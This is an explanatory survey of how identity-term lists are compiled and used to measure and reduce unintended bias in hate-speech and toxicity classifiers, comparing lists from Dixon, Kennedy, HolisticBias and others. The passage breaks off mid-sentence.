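# Identity-term lists in hate-speech detection: how they are compiled, how they are used and where they fail

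## Why classifiers mistake the names of groups for hate

An identity-term list is a set of words and phrases that name social groups, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "woman". Researchers choose the list in advance and use it to train or test software that detects hate speech. They need such lists because the software often flags harmless sentences just for containing a group's name. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early versions of their model at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for moderating online comments, gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained an ordinary model on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon, Li and colleagues had used. The model gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic,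 compared with 0.085 for "I am straight".

Dixon and colleagues call the fault unintended bias: a model performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others.

### How a classifier learns

A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores a text, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that the text is more likely to be hateful. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats everything above that as hate. People label thousands of example texts rather than writing rules for what counts as hate, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The model can learn any pattern that helps to predict the labels, including unintended ones.

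Labels differ between datasets. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark a tweet as hateful if it promoted violence, or if it attacked, abused or threatened people over a perceived characteristic such as race or gender. Other insults and swearing counted only as offensive. The Wikipedia comments are labelled for toxicity, which covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a tool built for toxicity also measures hate speech. Much of the work on identity terms uses toxicity data, so its numbers apply only loosely to hate speech.

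Hateful posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets at random from a single day in September 2022 and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, labeling 10,000 random tweets yields about 70 hateful examples. Most teams therefore search for posts with keywords they associate with hate, as *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes, or collect posts from sites where hate is common. For *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues used posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

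Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used a milder version of the same method to collect the Wikipedia data for *Ex Machina*. They first drew 37,611 discussion comments at random, and crowd workers found personal attacks in 0.9% of them. The researchers then added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for such attacks. Crowd workers found attacks in 16.9% of these.

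Choosing examples this way links harmless words to abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular Twitter dataset whose creators had searched for words likely to turn up abuse and collected many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. As a result, "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. A classifier trained on the dataset flagged 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% were abusive. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 uses of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Group names are thus one case of a wider sampling problem, and a list of group names would not correct the error with "football". *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) judges nearly all of 63 training datasets to be "radically unrepresentative".

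### Three kinds of model

How badly a skewed word distorts a score depends partly on the model. Three types recur in research on identity terms.

Bag-of-words logistic regression is the simplest. It counts the words in a text, ignores their order, multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{hate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_w \beta_w n_w)}}$$

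Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs, $\beta_w$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The word "gay" has the same weight in a slur, a news report and a wedding announcement. Other words can outweigh it but cannot change its contribution to the total.

A convolutional network takes some account of word order. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers, 128 in Liu and Avci's version) and slides small filters along the text, each covering two to four neighbouring words. It then computes the probability from each filter's strongest response. It can distinguish "hate gay people" from "gay people hate", but it mostly cannot detect a connection across ten words.

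BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on the labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Its many layers recompute the vector for each word from all the other words in the text, so "black" can have a different vector in every sentence. A final layer uses the result to classify the text as hate or non-hate. BERT can therefore treat a group's name differently in different sentences, but it may never learn to do so from skewed examples.

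### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose a classifier scores ten comments. Four are hateful and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Six are harmless and score 0.85, 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags five comments, three of them hateful. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful text that it doesn't flag.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
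|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the classifier flags | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| False negative rate | Share of hateful texts that it passes | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are hateful | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Recall | Share of hateful texts that it flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| AUC | Chance that a random hateful text outscores a random harmless one | 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83 |

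AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Precision depends heavily on how common hate is. If a classifier with the same 75% recall and a false positive rate of only 5% is run on 100,000 tweets, 700 of them hateful, it catches 525 hateful tweets and flags 4,965 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 10%. Among real classifiers, even the best that Tonneau and colleagues tested in 2024 did not exceed 50% in both precision and recall at any threshold.

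A classifier can also score very well overall while performing badly on comments that name a particular group. Dixon and colleagues' original model tended to mistake harmless uses of "gay" for toxicity, but it still had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary Wikipedia comments because very few of them contain the word. To detect this problem, evaluators have to compute error rates separately for the comments that name each group.

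### What the word counts show

Dixon and colleagues traced the mistake to their training data by comparing how often a term appears in toxic comments with how often it appears in all comments. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments.

Those figures do not directly give the number that matters to a classifier, which is the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic. Bayes' rule supplies it. About 9.6% of the comments are toxic overall, so

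$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\times P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

For "atheist", the same calculation gives 0.0009 × 0.096 ÷ 0.001, or about 9%, slightly below the figure for the average comment. The last column below gives the results for a selection of the terms.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied toxic share |
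|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) found that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in the full dataset were toxic, compared with 13.1% of the 1,123 containing "black". The figures for rare words are less reliable because the percentages are rounded and the counts are tiny. "Bisexual" occurs in roughly 38 of the 127,820 training comments, and perhaps one of those is toxic.

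About 640 comments in the training set contain "gay". A model that flags all of them is right more often than wrong, and its roughly 270 mistakes make up only 0.2% of the data. Learning which uses are harmless would therefore reduce the training error very little. Dixon and colleagues similarly explain that their network could in principle learn to use context, but that there were too few harmless examples to produce an error signal that required it.

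The problem is worst in short sentences. In a long comment, other words can lower the score, but "I am gay" has only "I" and "am" to offset "gay". Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data also tend to be short, so a brief harmless statement resembles them in length as well as vocabulary.

The word "gay" is about 13 times as frequent in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, partly because it is used as an insult. But the 58% also depends on how the data was gathered, because that affects the proportion of toxic comments in the sample. If toxic comments were as rare as personal attacks were in Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample (0.9%), and the word kept its frequency within each class, Bayes' rule would put the toxic share of comments with "gay" at roughly 10%, so flagging them all would be wrong about nine times in ten.

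The bias affects people differently depending on how a website uses the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues reserve the word "unfair" for this effect on people. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, discussing gay topics there becomes harder. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one as they approve it, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments wait longer. If they publish in batches, the same bias may not harm any commenter.

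### Judging a name by the words around it

Kennedy and colleagues give two texts containing the word "black" that a better classifier would have to tell apart. One, from the *New York Times*, reports that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". In the other, an anonymous Gab user writes that black people will always be the most backward race in the world. A fine-tuned BERT model flagged both as hate speech.

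They use "contextualising" to mean making the model interpret a group's name in light of the words around it, rather than ignore the name. "We should get rid of all the weeds" is gardening advice, but replacing "weeds" with "Muslims" makes it a call for persecution. A classifier that ignored the name would have to treat the two sentences alike.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that classifiers have typically scored a passage from its text alone, without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. A reclaimed slur, an insulting name that members of a group use among themselves without hostility, can therefore look identical to an attack. So can a sentence that quotes abuse to object to it. Even a classifier that considers the neighbouring words cannot always tell these uses from attacks.

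Later models have shown the same fault. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Jigsaw's Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring toxicity, disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content. Perspective shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its makers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. By contrast, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models that take instructions in plain words and found that gaps in false positives between groups shrank towards zero once the wording was the same for every group.

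Platforms seldom know the demographics of the people who write and read comments, so researchers who want to reduce or measure the bias usually work from the words themselves, using an identity-term list. In training, they use the list to choose which comments to rebalance or which words a model should rely on less. In testing, they put names from the list into otherwise identical sentences, so that any difference in score comes from the name. Many teams use one list for both jobs, which is convenient but risky because, if the list omits a group, training does nothing to reduce bias against that group and testing will not reveal the problem.

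## Compiling a list

Anyone who compiles an identity-term list has to decide which groups to cover and which words to use for each. Researchers have done this in four ways. Some write down terms they can think of, some pick the words that a trained classifier weights most heavily, some ask people how they describe themselves, and some start from the groups that a law or a website's rules protect. The resulting lists vary widely in length and share few words.

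### Writing terms down by hand

Dixon and colleagues report that they "manually created" a set of 51 common identity terms, but they do not explain who chose the terms or what made a term common. Their test sentences seem to use only 50. The charts of error rates in their paper show 50 terms, and *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) lists the same 50 in an appendix.

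Dixon and colleagues give Wikipedia frequencies for "atheist", "feminist" and "islam", but none of the three is among the 50 test terms. So the lists of 51 and 50 terms differ by more than one dropped word. If the frequency count covered 51 terms including these three, at least two of the 50 test terms were not in it. Grammar may explain why "islam" is missing, since many of the test sentences have the form "I am a ___ person", but it doesn't explain the absence of "atheist", which fits that form.

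Of the 50 terms, 17 concern ethnicity or nationality, 14 sexuality or gender, 8 religion, 8 age and 3 disability. The list includes both "gay" and "straight", "black" and "white", and "old" and "young", pairs that testers need for comparison.

Compiling a list by hand is quick, and the list can include groups that rarely appear in the data. For example, "bisexual" is so rare in the Wikipedia comments that nobody would have found it by searching them for suspicious words.

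Such a list is limited to the terms its makers thought of. Dixon and colleagues' 50 terms include "female" but not "woman", "Sikh" but not "Hindu", and "Canadian" but not "Arab", and they include no word for migrants. "Millennial" is missing an "n" in both printed versions of the list, so a test built from either one would show how a classifier treats the misspelling. Attanasio and colleagues object more generally that practitioners must decide in advance which vulnerable groups their data contains.

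Liu and Avci also supplied their terms by hand. They print only five in their paper, "gay", "homosexual", "queer", "teenage" and "lesbian", and put the full list in a separate supplementary file. All five are on Dixon and colleagues' list, and Liu and Avci used that team's sentence templates, but they do not say that they also took the terms from it. They admit that their method resembles a blacklist (a fixed set of forbidden words) and has the same drawbacks.

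A list can also be narrow on purpose. In 2019 Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini needed only words for women, because they were testing misogyny detectors. They used 12: "she", "woman", "women", "girl", "girls", "lady", "ladies", "mother", "daughter", "sister", "wife" and "girlfriend". None of these is on Dixon and colleagues' list.

Fersini, Nozza and Rosso's Italian counterpart from 2020 has 18 entries, the singular and plural forms of nine nouns. It is not a translation of the English list. It includes the Italian for "grandmother" and "housewife" but not for "wife", "daughter" or "sister", so a detector's results in the two languages partly reflect differences in the words listed.

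### Reading terms off a trained model

Kennedy and colleagues let a classifier nominate the words. They trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on 24,353 Gab posts, of which annotators had marked 2,027 as hateful. Instead of plain word counts, this version used TF-IDF values, which count a word for more if few posts contain it. In the basic form,

$$x_w = n_w \log\frac{N}{d_w}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the post, $N$ is the number of posts and $d_w$ is the number of posts containing $w$. Kennedy and colleagues went through the words with the highest weights and picked out 25 that identify a group.

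The choice was therefore partly manual. The researchers do not report how far down the ranking they read, so someone repeating the procedure could end up with 20 words or 40.

The next table sets their list beside Dixon and colleagues', with the words that appear on both in italics.

| Kind of group | Dixon and colleagues, 50 terms | Kennedy and colleagues, 25 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | bisexual, *gay*, heterosexual, *homosexual*, *lesbian*, lgbt, lgbtq, queer, straight | *gay*, *homosexual*, homosexuality, *lesbian* |
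| Gender | female, male, nonbinary, trans, *transgender* | *transgender*, woman, women |
| Ethnicity and nationality | african, african american, american, asian, *black*, canadian, chinese, european, hispanic, indian, japanese, latina, latino, latinx, *mexican*, middle eastern, *white* | africans, *black*, blacks, brown, *mexican*, *white*, whites |
| Religion | buddhist, catholic, christian, *jewish*, *muslim*, protestant, sikh, taoist | allah, islam, islamic, jew, *jewish*, jews, *muslim*, muslims |
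| Age | elderly, middle aged, millenial, old, older, teenage, young, younger | none |
| Disability | blind, deaf, paralyzed | none |
| Other | none | democat, race, religion |

Some of Kennedy and colleagues' 25 words are odd choices for a list of groups. "Race" and "religion" are topics, and "allah" is a name for God. The researchers were aware of this and describe the words as identifying "a group in general" rather than only social groups. They later used the list to select *New York Times* articles for a test. Because "race" can also mean a contest, an article about a Senate race would qualify.

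"Democat" is presumably "democrat", and the slip may be only in the printed table. Kennedy and colleagues describe the sample in their article test as balanced across the 25 words, and it has 12,500 articles, or 500 for each word. 500 *New York Times* articles are very unlikely to contain "democat". Attanasio and colleagues reprint the list with the spelling corrected and without comment, but they give its length as 24 in their main text and include all 25 words in their appendix. Teams that copy the list from different papers will therefore train on slightly different words.

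A list made this way mostly records which groups were under attack in one collection of posts. A word gets a high weight if it appears in a much larger share of hateful posts than of harmless ones, and appears often enough to affect training. About 8% of the Gab training posts were hateful, so a group's name that occurred in 200 posts, half of them hateful, would probably rank high. A name that occurred in two posts, both hateful, probably wouldn't, because standard training methods limit weights that rest on few examples. A name that never occurred could not rank at all. Kennedy and colleagues' list has five words connected with Islam and three for Jews, but none for disabled people, which reflects the posts on Gab rather than who suffers abuse in general.

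A high weight also does not prove that a group was the target. "White" and "whites" are on the list, likely in part because posts attacking black people often compare them with white people, as in the Gab post about South Africa that Kennedy and colleagues quote.

The same researchers' second dataset shows how much a list depends on its source. For Stormfront, they kept only those of the 25 words on the Gab list that also ranked high in a classifier trained on Stormfront sentences. Ten remained: "black", "blacks", "brown", "homosexual", "islam", "jew", "jewish", "jews", "mexican" and "muslim". The new list left out "white", perhaps because the word is also common in harmless sentences on a white supremacist forum. It also left out all the words for women, as well as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender". It included "muslim" but not "muslims", which can hardly reflect a difference between groups.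 Because all ten words had to come from the Gab list, a word that was important only on Stormfront could not be included.

A different model would also have produced a different list. When Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average contribution to the hate scores that a fine-tuned BERT gave to Gab posts, only five of the top 20 were on their list. Most of the others were slurs, but they also included "mosques", "muhammad" and unrelated words such as "nitrous". Attanasio and colleagues used another measure, which picks out words whose representations in BERT depend little on the surrounding words. For an English misogyny dataset, the top ten included "girls" but also "shut", "stupid" and "trying".

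To reduce noise, Attanasio and colleagues left out any word found in 1% of the texts or fewer. This cutoff would have excluded "gay", which appears in only 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments. The researchers suggest using the words their method extracts as a starting point for finding problems, and advise against building new models on those words alone.

This approach finds words the classifier relies on, including some that researchers might not have thought of, so it works well for choosing which words to correct for in training. It is much less suited to testing, because it tends to leave out the groups that a classifier treats well. Kennedy and colleagues' list has no "straight", "Christian" or "man" to compare with "gay", "Muslim" or "woman".

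### Asking people how they describe themselves

HolisticBias, a set of test sentences from researchers at Meta, is built around a much longer list. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes its 594 terms, grouped under 13 headings: ability, age, body type, characteristics, culture, gender and sex, nationality, politics, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, and "nonce". The nonce terms are invented words, included to show how a model responds to a description it was not trained on.

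The researchers first brainstormed terms for each heading. They then used fastText, a program that represents words as vectors, to find the 50 words closest to each term, and selected the relevant ones. They took synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Antonyms can add the comparison terms that a model-derived list lacks, and the finished list includes "able-bodied" and "neurotypical".

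More than two dozen people then took part in commenting on the list and adding terms from their own experience. They included specialists in racial justice and in the language that disabled people prefer, and members of Asian American and Pacific Islander, Black, Latinx and LGBTQ+ communities. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) also mentions civil rights and policy experts. According to the announcement, the list uses terms people use to identify themselves "rather than just common dictionary terms".

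This is only partly true of the finished list, which also contains "trailer trash" and "hideous", terms few people would choose for themselves, and includes "wheelchair-bound" as well as "wheelchair-user". Smith and colleagues mark some terms as "dispreferred" or "polarizing", but in *I’m sorry to hear that* they warn that these labels are contentious and not authoritative.

A broader list can reveal bias that shorter lists miss. Smith and colleagues ran their sentences through a classifier that detects offensive dialogue, and it tended to rate simple sentences such as "I'm ___" as very likely offensive when they named marginalised groups. The terms affected included "gay", as expected from the shorter lists, and "with a limb difference", which Dixon and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues could not have tested with their lists.

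The list's 594 terms still leave large gaps. *I'm sorry to hear that* acknowledges that the list includes only a small handful of nationalities and the most basic terms for race and ethnicity, although Meta AI presents it as a way to learn whether a model is biased against Japanese people and not just Asian people in general. The list is also restricted to US English. Many of the groups on it were probably not represented among its couple of dozen contributors.

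The words people choose for themselves may differ from the words others use to attack them, or even to discuss them politely. "Homosexual" is on both Dixon and colleagues' list and Kennedy and colleagues'. Matsick (2022) notes that this label, compared with "lesbian/gay", lowers some heterosexual people's support for sexual minorities. A list restricted to preferred terms might drop the word, and a classifier could then keep treating it as a sign of hate in news reports and old court rulings without anyone noticing. It seems better to keep such words and mark them as contested.

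Preferred terms also change, so Smith and colleagues call HolisticBias a "living" dataset and invite outsiders to propose additions. Meta AI announced a list of more than 500 terms in May 2022, and the conference paper that December reported 594. Adding terms can keep the list up to date, but two teams that tested with HolisticBias a year apart may have used different words.

### Starting from a law or a policy

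Laws against hate speech and platforms' rules usually specify which characteristics they protect, such as race, religion or disability. Researchers who build a list from these characteristics have a reason to include a group even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves or it rarely appears in a dataset. The list also matches the rules that moderators have to enforce.

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) provides several such lists for grading the explanations that language models give when they classify a post. One of the four parts of the grade depends on whether the explanation mentions a group on the chosen list. The default list is based on the United Nations' web page about the targets of hate speech. Users can switch to lists for Meta, YouTube or Twitter, or supply their own.

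The English version of the UN list has about 190 country names and just over 90 other entries. It includes Yazidis, Druze, Alawites and stateless people, whom neither Dixon and colleagues nor Kennedy and colleagues cover. But it has no entry for women or transgender people, and its "Sex" heading contains only sexual orientations, "queer" and "lgbt".

This could considerably lower the overall grade, which is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1. If a model labels a post hateful but its explanation names no listed group, it gets 0 for identifying the target and 0 for consistency, which requires an identified target. An otherwise perfect explanation that a post attacks women would therefore get at most 0.5 if it mentioned no other group. The country names cause a similar problem. The list includes "Mexico" but not "Mexican", so "this post attacks Mexicans" would not count as naming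 a group either.

The groups covered depend on which list is used. Meta's list includes women, transgender people and castes such as Dalits, but no age groups. YouTube's includes age groups, castes, military veterans and victims of various crimes. Twitter's includes age groups but no castes.

The lists also vary by language. The Korean list starts with women and girls and includes speakers of minority languages, journalists and human rights activists. The Chinese list contains peoples, including Mexicans, Palestinians and Tibetans, where the English list has countries. If a model identifies targets better in Korean than in English, differences between the lists may be part of the reason.

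These problems arise largely because policies name only kinds of groups, so someone still has to choose the words. Hu and Lee's entries for ethnicity are identical under the UN and Meta headings, down to a repeated "asian" and the same anti-black slur, so the words almost certainly come from the researchers rather than either organisation. Even when a policy covers disabled people, researchers still have to decide whether to write "deaf", "hard of hearing" or "hearing-impaired".

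### How far the lists agree

| List | Size | Where the terms came from | Kinds of group covered | Obvious absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 51 reported, 50 in the test sentences | Researchers' own choice | Sexuality, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, age, disability | "Woman", "Hindu", "Arab", migrants |
| Liu and Avci | 5 printed, the rest in a supplement | Supplied by hand | Sexuality and age among the five | Five terms are too few to judge |
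| Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini | 12 | Researchers' words for women | Women | "Female", and all other groups by design |
| Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (Italian) | 18 | Researchers' words for women | Women | Italian for "wife", "daughter" and "sister" |
| Kennedy and colleagues, Gab | 25 | Top words of a bag-of-words classifier | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender, sexuality, one political party | "Bisexual", "Christian", migrants, age, disability |
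| Kennedy and colleagues, Stormfront | 10 | Gab terms that also ranked high on Stormfront | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, sexuality | "Gay", "muslims", women |
| Smith and colleagues (HolisticBias) | 594 | Brainstorming, automatic expansion, consultation | 12 kinds, plus invented words | Most nationalities, English from outside the US |
| Hu and Lee, English UN list | About 285 | UN categories filled with words | Nationality, ethnicity, religion, disability, sexuality, migrants | Women, transgender people, age, most names of peoples |

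Dixon and colleagues' list of 50 terms and Kennedy and colleagues' list of 25 share nine: "black", "gay", "homosexual", "jewish", "lesbian", "mexican", "muslim", "transgender" and "white". Together the two lists contain 66 different terms, so the overlap is about 14%. "Islam" would be a tenth shared term if one counted the terms in Dixon and colleagues' frequency table.

Dixon and colleagues' list has a word for nearly every group on Kennedy and colleagues' list, but often in a different form, such as "african" instead of "africans" or "female" instead of "woman". Dixon and colleagues needed adjectives that fit into their sentences, whereas Kennedy and colleagues took words as Gab users wrote them. Kennedy and colleagues' list leaves out many more of the groups on Dixon and colleagues' list. It has no words for Asians, Christians, old people or blind people.

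Different forms of a word matter because a program that looks for exact matches will find "mexican" but miss "mexicans". A match also doesn't guarantee that the word names a group. "Straight", "blind", "brown" and "old" have everyday uses, and Smith and colleagues found that a chatbot was often confused by "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are terms for sexualities but also have other meanings.

Whether a term belongs on a list also depends on what the list is for. Hu and Lee have a reason to include slurs, since they want to recognise any mention of a group. But if a list is used to make a classifier rely less on certain words, including slurs would make it discount some of the best evidence of hate. Kennedy and colleagues kept slurs off their list, though their classifier gave slurs a great deal of weight.

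None of the four methods is good enough alone, but they can make up for one another's weaknesses. A sensible order would be to start with the kinds of groups named in a policy, ask members of those groups for words, add the words outsiders use, and then search the data for missing forms and for group names that a trained classifier weighs heavily. Leaving out even two words can make results much worse, as Attanasio and colleagues found when they removed "woman" and "women" from Kennedy and colleagues' list.

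### Documenting a new list

*I’m sorry to hear that* defends lists partly on grounds of accountability. Choosing terms always means sorting people into categories, but a written list at least lets others see the choice and trace a failure to a particular word. That only works if the list's makers record what they did. A short procedure would be:

1. State what the list is for (training, testing or both), and which language, country and dataset it is meant to suit.
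2. Record where each term came from. For terms taken from a model, give the training data, the type of model, and how far down the ranking someone read.
3. Assign each term to a group, and name the comparison terms. Write down which groups you considered and left out, and why.
4. Publish the exact strings that the program searches for, as a file. Specify how it handles capitals, plurals and parts of words, and check that the number in the paper matches the number in the file.
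5. Count how often each term occurs in the data and how often the text is hateful. Read a sample of the matches to see whether the word really names the group.
6. Mark terms that are slurs, contested or ambiguous.
7. Give the list a version number and a date, and log every later change, including corrected spellings.

For "homosexual" in the Wikipedia comments, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
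|---|---|
| String | homosexual (whole word, any capitals) |
| Forms not matched | homosexuals, homosexuality |
| Group | Gay and lesbian people |
| Comparison terms | heterosexual, straight |
| Source | Chosen by hand |
| Frequency | About 250 of 127,820 comments, roughly 38% of them toxic |
| Status | Contested; "gay" and "lesbian" listed separately |
| Version | 1.0, with the date |

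## Using a list to change the training data

The most direct use of a finished list is to change the examples a classifier learns from without changing the model. Some teams add harmless text containing the listed terms, or give certain examples more weight. Others edit the text, replacing the terms with something more general or deleting them. Deletion is the crudest of these methods because it discards part of every comment that names a group.

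### Adding examples

Dixon and colleagues wanted comments containing each identity term to be no more toxic than comments in general. Suppose a term appears in $N$ comments, $T$ of them toxic, and $p$ is the toxic share of the whole dataset. The number of harmless examples to add is then

$$a = \frac{T}{p} - N$$

"Gay" appears in about 640 of the training comments, and about 370 of those are toxic. Lowering that share to $p$, which is 9.6%, takes roughly 3,200 non-toxic additions. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages in all, for the terms with the most lopsided counts, so most of the passages probably contained "gay".

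They also balanced the data within bands of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their convolutional network was sensitive to length. Otherwise the network could have learned to treat "gay" as harmless in long comments and toxic in short ones.

The new passages came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers presumed to be harmless. To check, they labelled 1,000 of the passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. This took much less work than searching for more harmless discussion comments.

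Any extra training text might help a classifier, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The table below compares the three versions on ordinary comments and on the team's template sentences. The last column is the sum of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Summed false positive gaps |
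|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| With balanced passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

The balanced passages reduced the bias with almost no loss in performance, though much of the bias remained. The random passages didn't help. The last column presumably combines the ten training runs for each version, because gaps for 50 terms cannot add up to more than 50. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 11.

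In their 2022 survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues object that a fixed set of artificial sentences cannot reveal new biases that the added text introduces. For instance, the network might have learned that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose, which would do little to help people who use the word on a forum.

A test on real posts gave weaker results. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, examined a model that Twitter used to keep mildly abusive tweets out of recommendations. They listed words that were common in its false positives, including identity terms, reclaimed slurs and names of countries. For each word, they added random tweets containing it, half as many as the harmless examples already in the training data. This added about 46,000 tweets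 to the existing 515,000.

For each keyword, Yee and colleagues measured how often a random abusive tweet without the word scored higher than a random harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst keywords shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, but some keywords improved while others got worse, and further experiments did not explain the difference. Overall AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.961, and precision averaged across levels of recall fell from 0.657 to 0.645, the latter a change small enough to be due to chance. They judged the new model better but called the gains in fairness minimal.

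Part of the reason may be that the additions were too small. If 58% of the examples containing a word are toxic, increasing the number of harmless ones by half lowers the toxic share only to 48%. Dixon and colleagues aimed for about 10%. The Twitter sample also included some 8,000 abusive tweets, because the team kept everything from a random draw.

Teams without a supply of new text can make examples by identity swap, replacing one identity term with another and keeping the label. For example, they would copy "Some people are gay", labelled harmless, as "Some people are straight" with the same label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested this method, which they called counterfactual augmentation, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and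 colleagues (2022) used word vectors to build the list of swappable pairs automatically, and reported smaller differences in model output between swapped sentences on two tasks.

Swapping identity terms takes little work, but it can produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues give the example "He gives birth" and argue that the method becomes impractical when there are many groups. The label copied from the original sentence can also be wrong, since an insult built on a stereotype about one group may mean nothing when it names another.

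### Weighting examples

Instead of adding text, a team can make existing examples count for more in training. Liu and Avci tried a simple version of this as a baseline for their own method, an attribution penalty. They multiplied the training error by 10 for every comment containing a listed term, choosing 10 because it gave the best F1 on a separate set of comments. Their results for this baseline and for a placeholder, which the next part describes, are below.

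| Version | AUC, all real comments | AUC, real comments with listed terms | AUC, template sentences | Summed false positive gaps | Summed false negative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Listed terms count 10 times | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One placeholder for all terms | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weighting improved performance on real comments but not on the template sentences, where false positive gaps grew slightly, as one would expect when toxic and harmless examples are multiplied alike. If 58% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, they still carry 58% of the weight given to comments with that word, and the association now counts ten times as much in training. The average contribution of "homosexual" to the toxicity score rose from 0.085 to 0.388. Real test comments have the same skew as the training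 data, so a model that relies on the association scores better on them.

Weights can correct the skew if they depend on the label as well as the term. Zhang and colleagues give each comment the weight

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

where $y$ is the comment's label, $z$ is the identity information in it, $P(y\mid z)$ is how often that label goes with that information in the data, and $Q(y)$ is how often the label would occur in data free of discrimination. For "gay", 57.4% of comments are toxic. Taking the overall toxic rate of 9.6% for $Q$, each toxic comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 ÷ 0.574, or about 0.17. Each harmless one gets 0.904 ÷ 0.426, or about 2.1. The toxic comments then carry 9.6% of the weight for "gay", the same as for any other word.

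The researchers estimate $P(y\mid z)$ by training classifiers on part of the data and predicting the labels of the rest. They tested the method, which doesn't require collecting new text, on three datasets and found it comparable to adding or swapping examples.

The method makes two strong assumptions: that toxicity in the ideal data is unrelated to which group a comment names, and that only selection by label and identity term distorted the real data. But people who abuse others online single out some groups, so comments naming those groups may be toxic more often wherever the classifier runs. Weighting also cannot add contexts that the data lacks. By the formula, the single toxic comment that probably contains "bisexual" would count about three times, which gives one comment a lot of influence.

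### Replacing terms with a more general word

Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, edited the text instead. Their idea was to keep some of a word's meaning while hiding which group it names. They tried several kinds of replacement:

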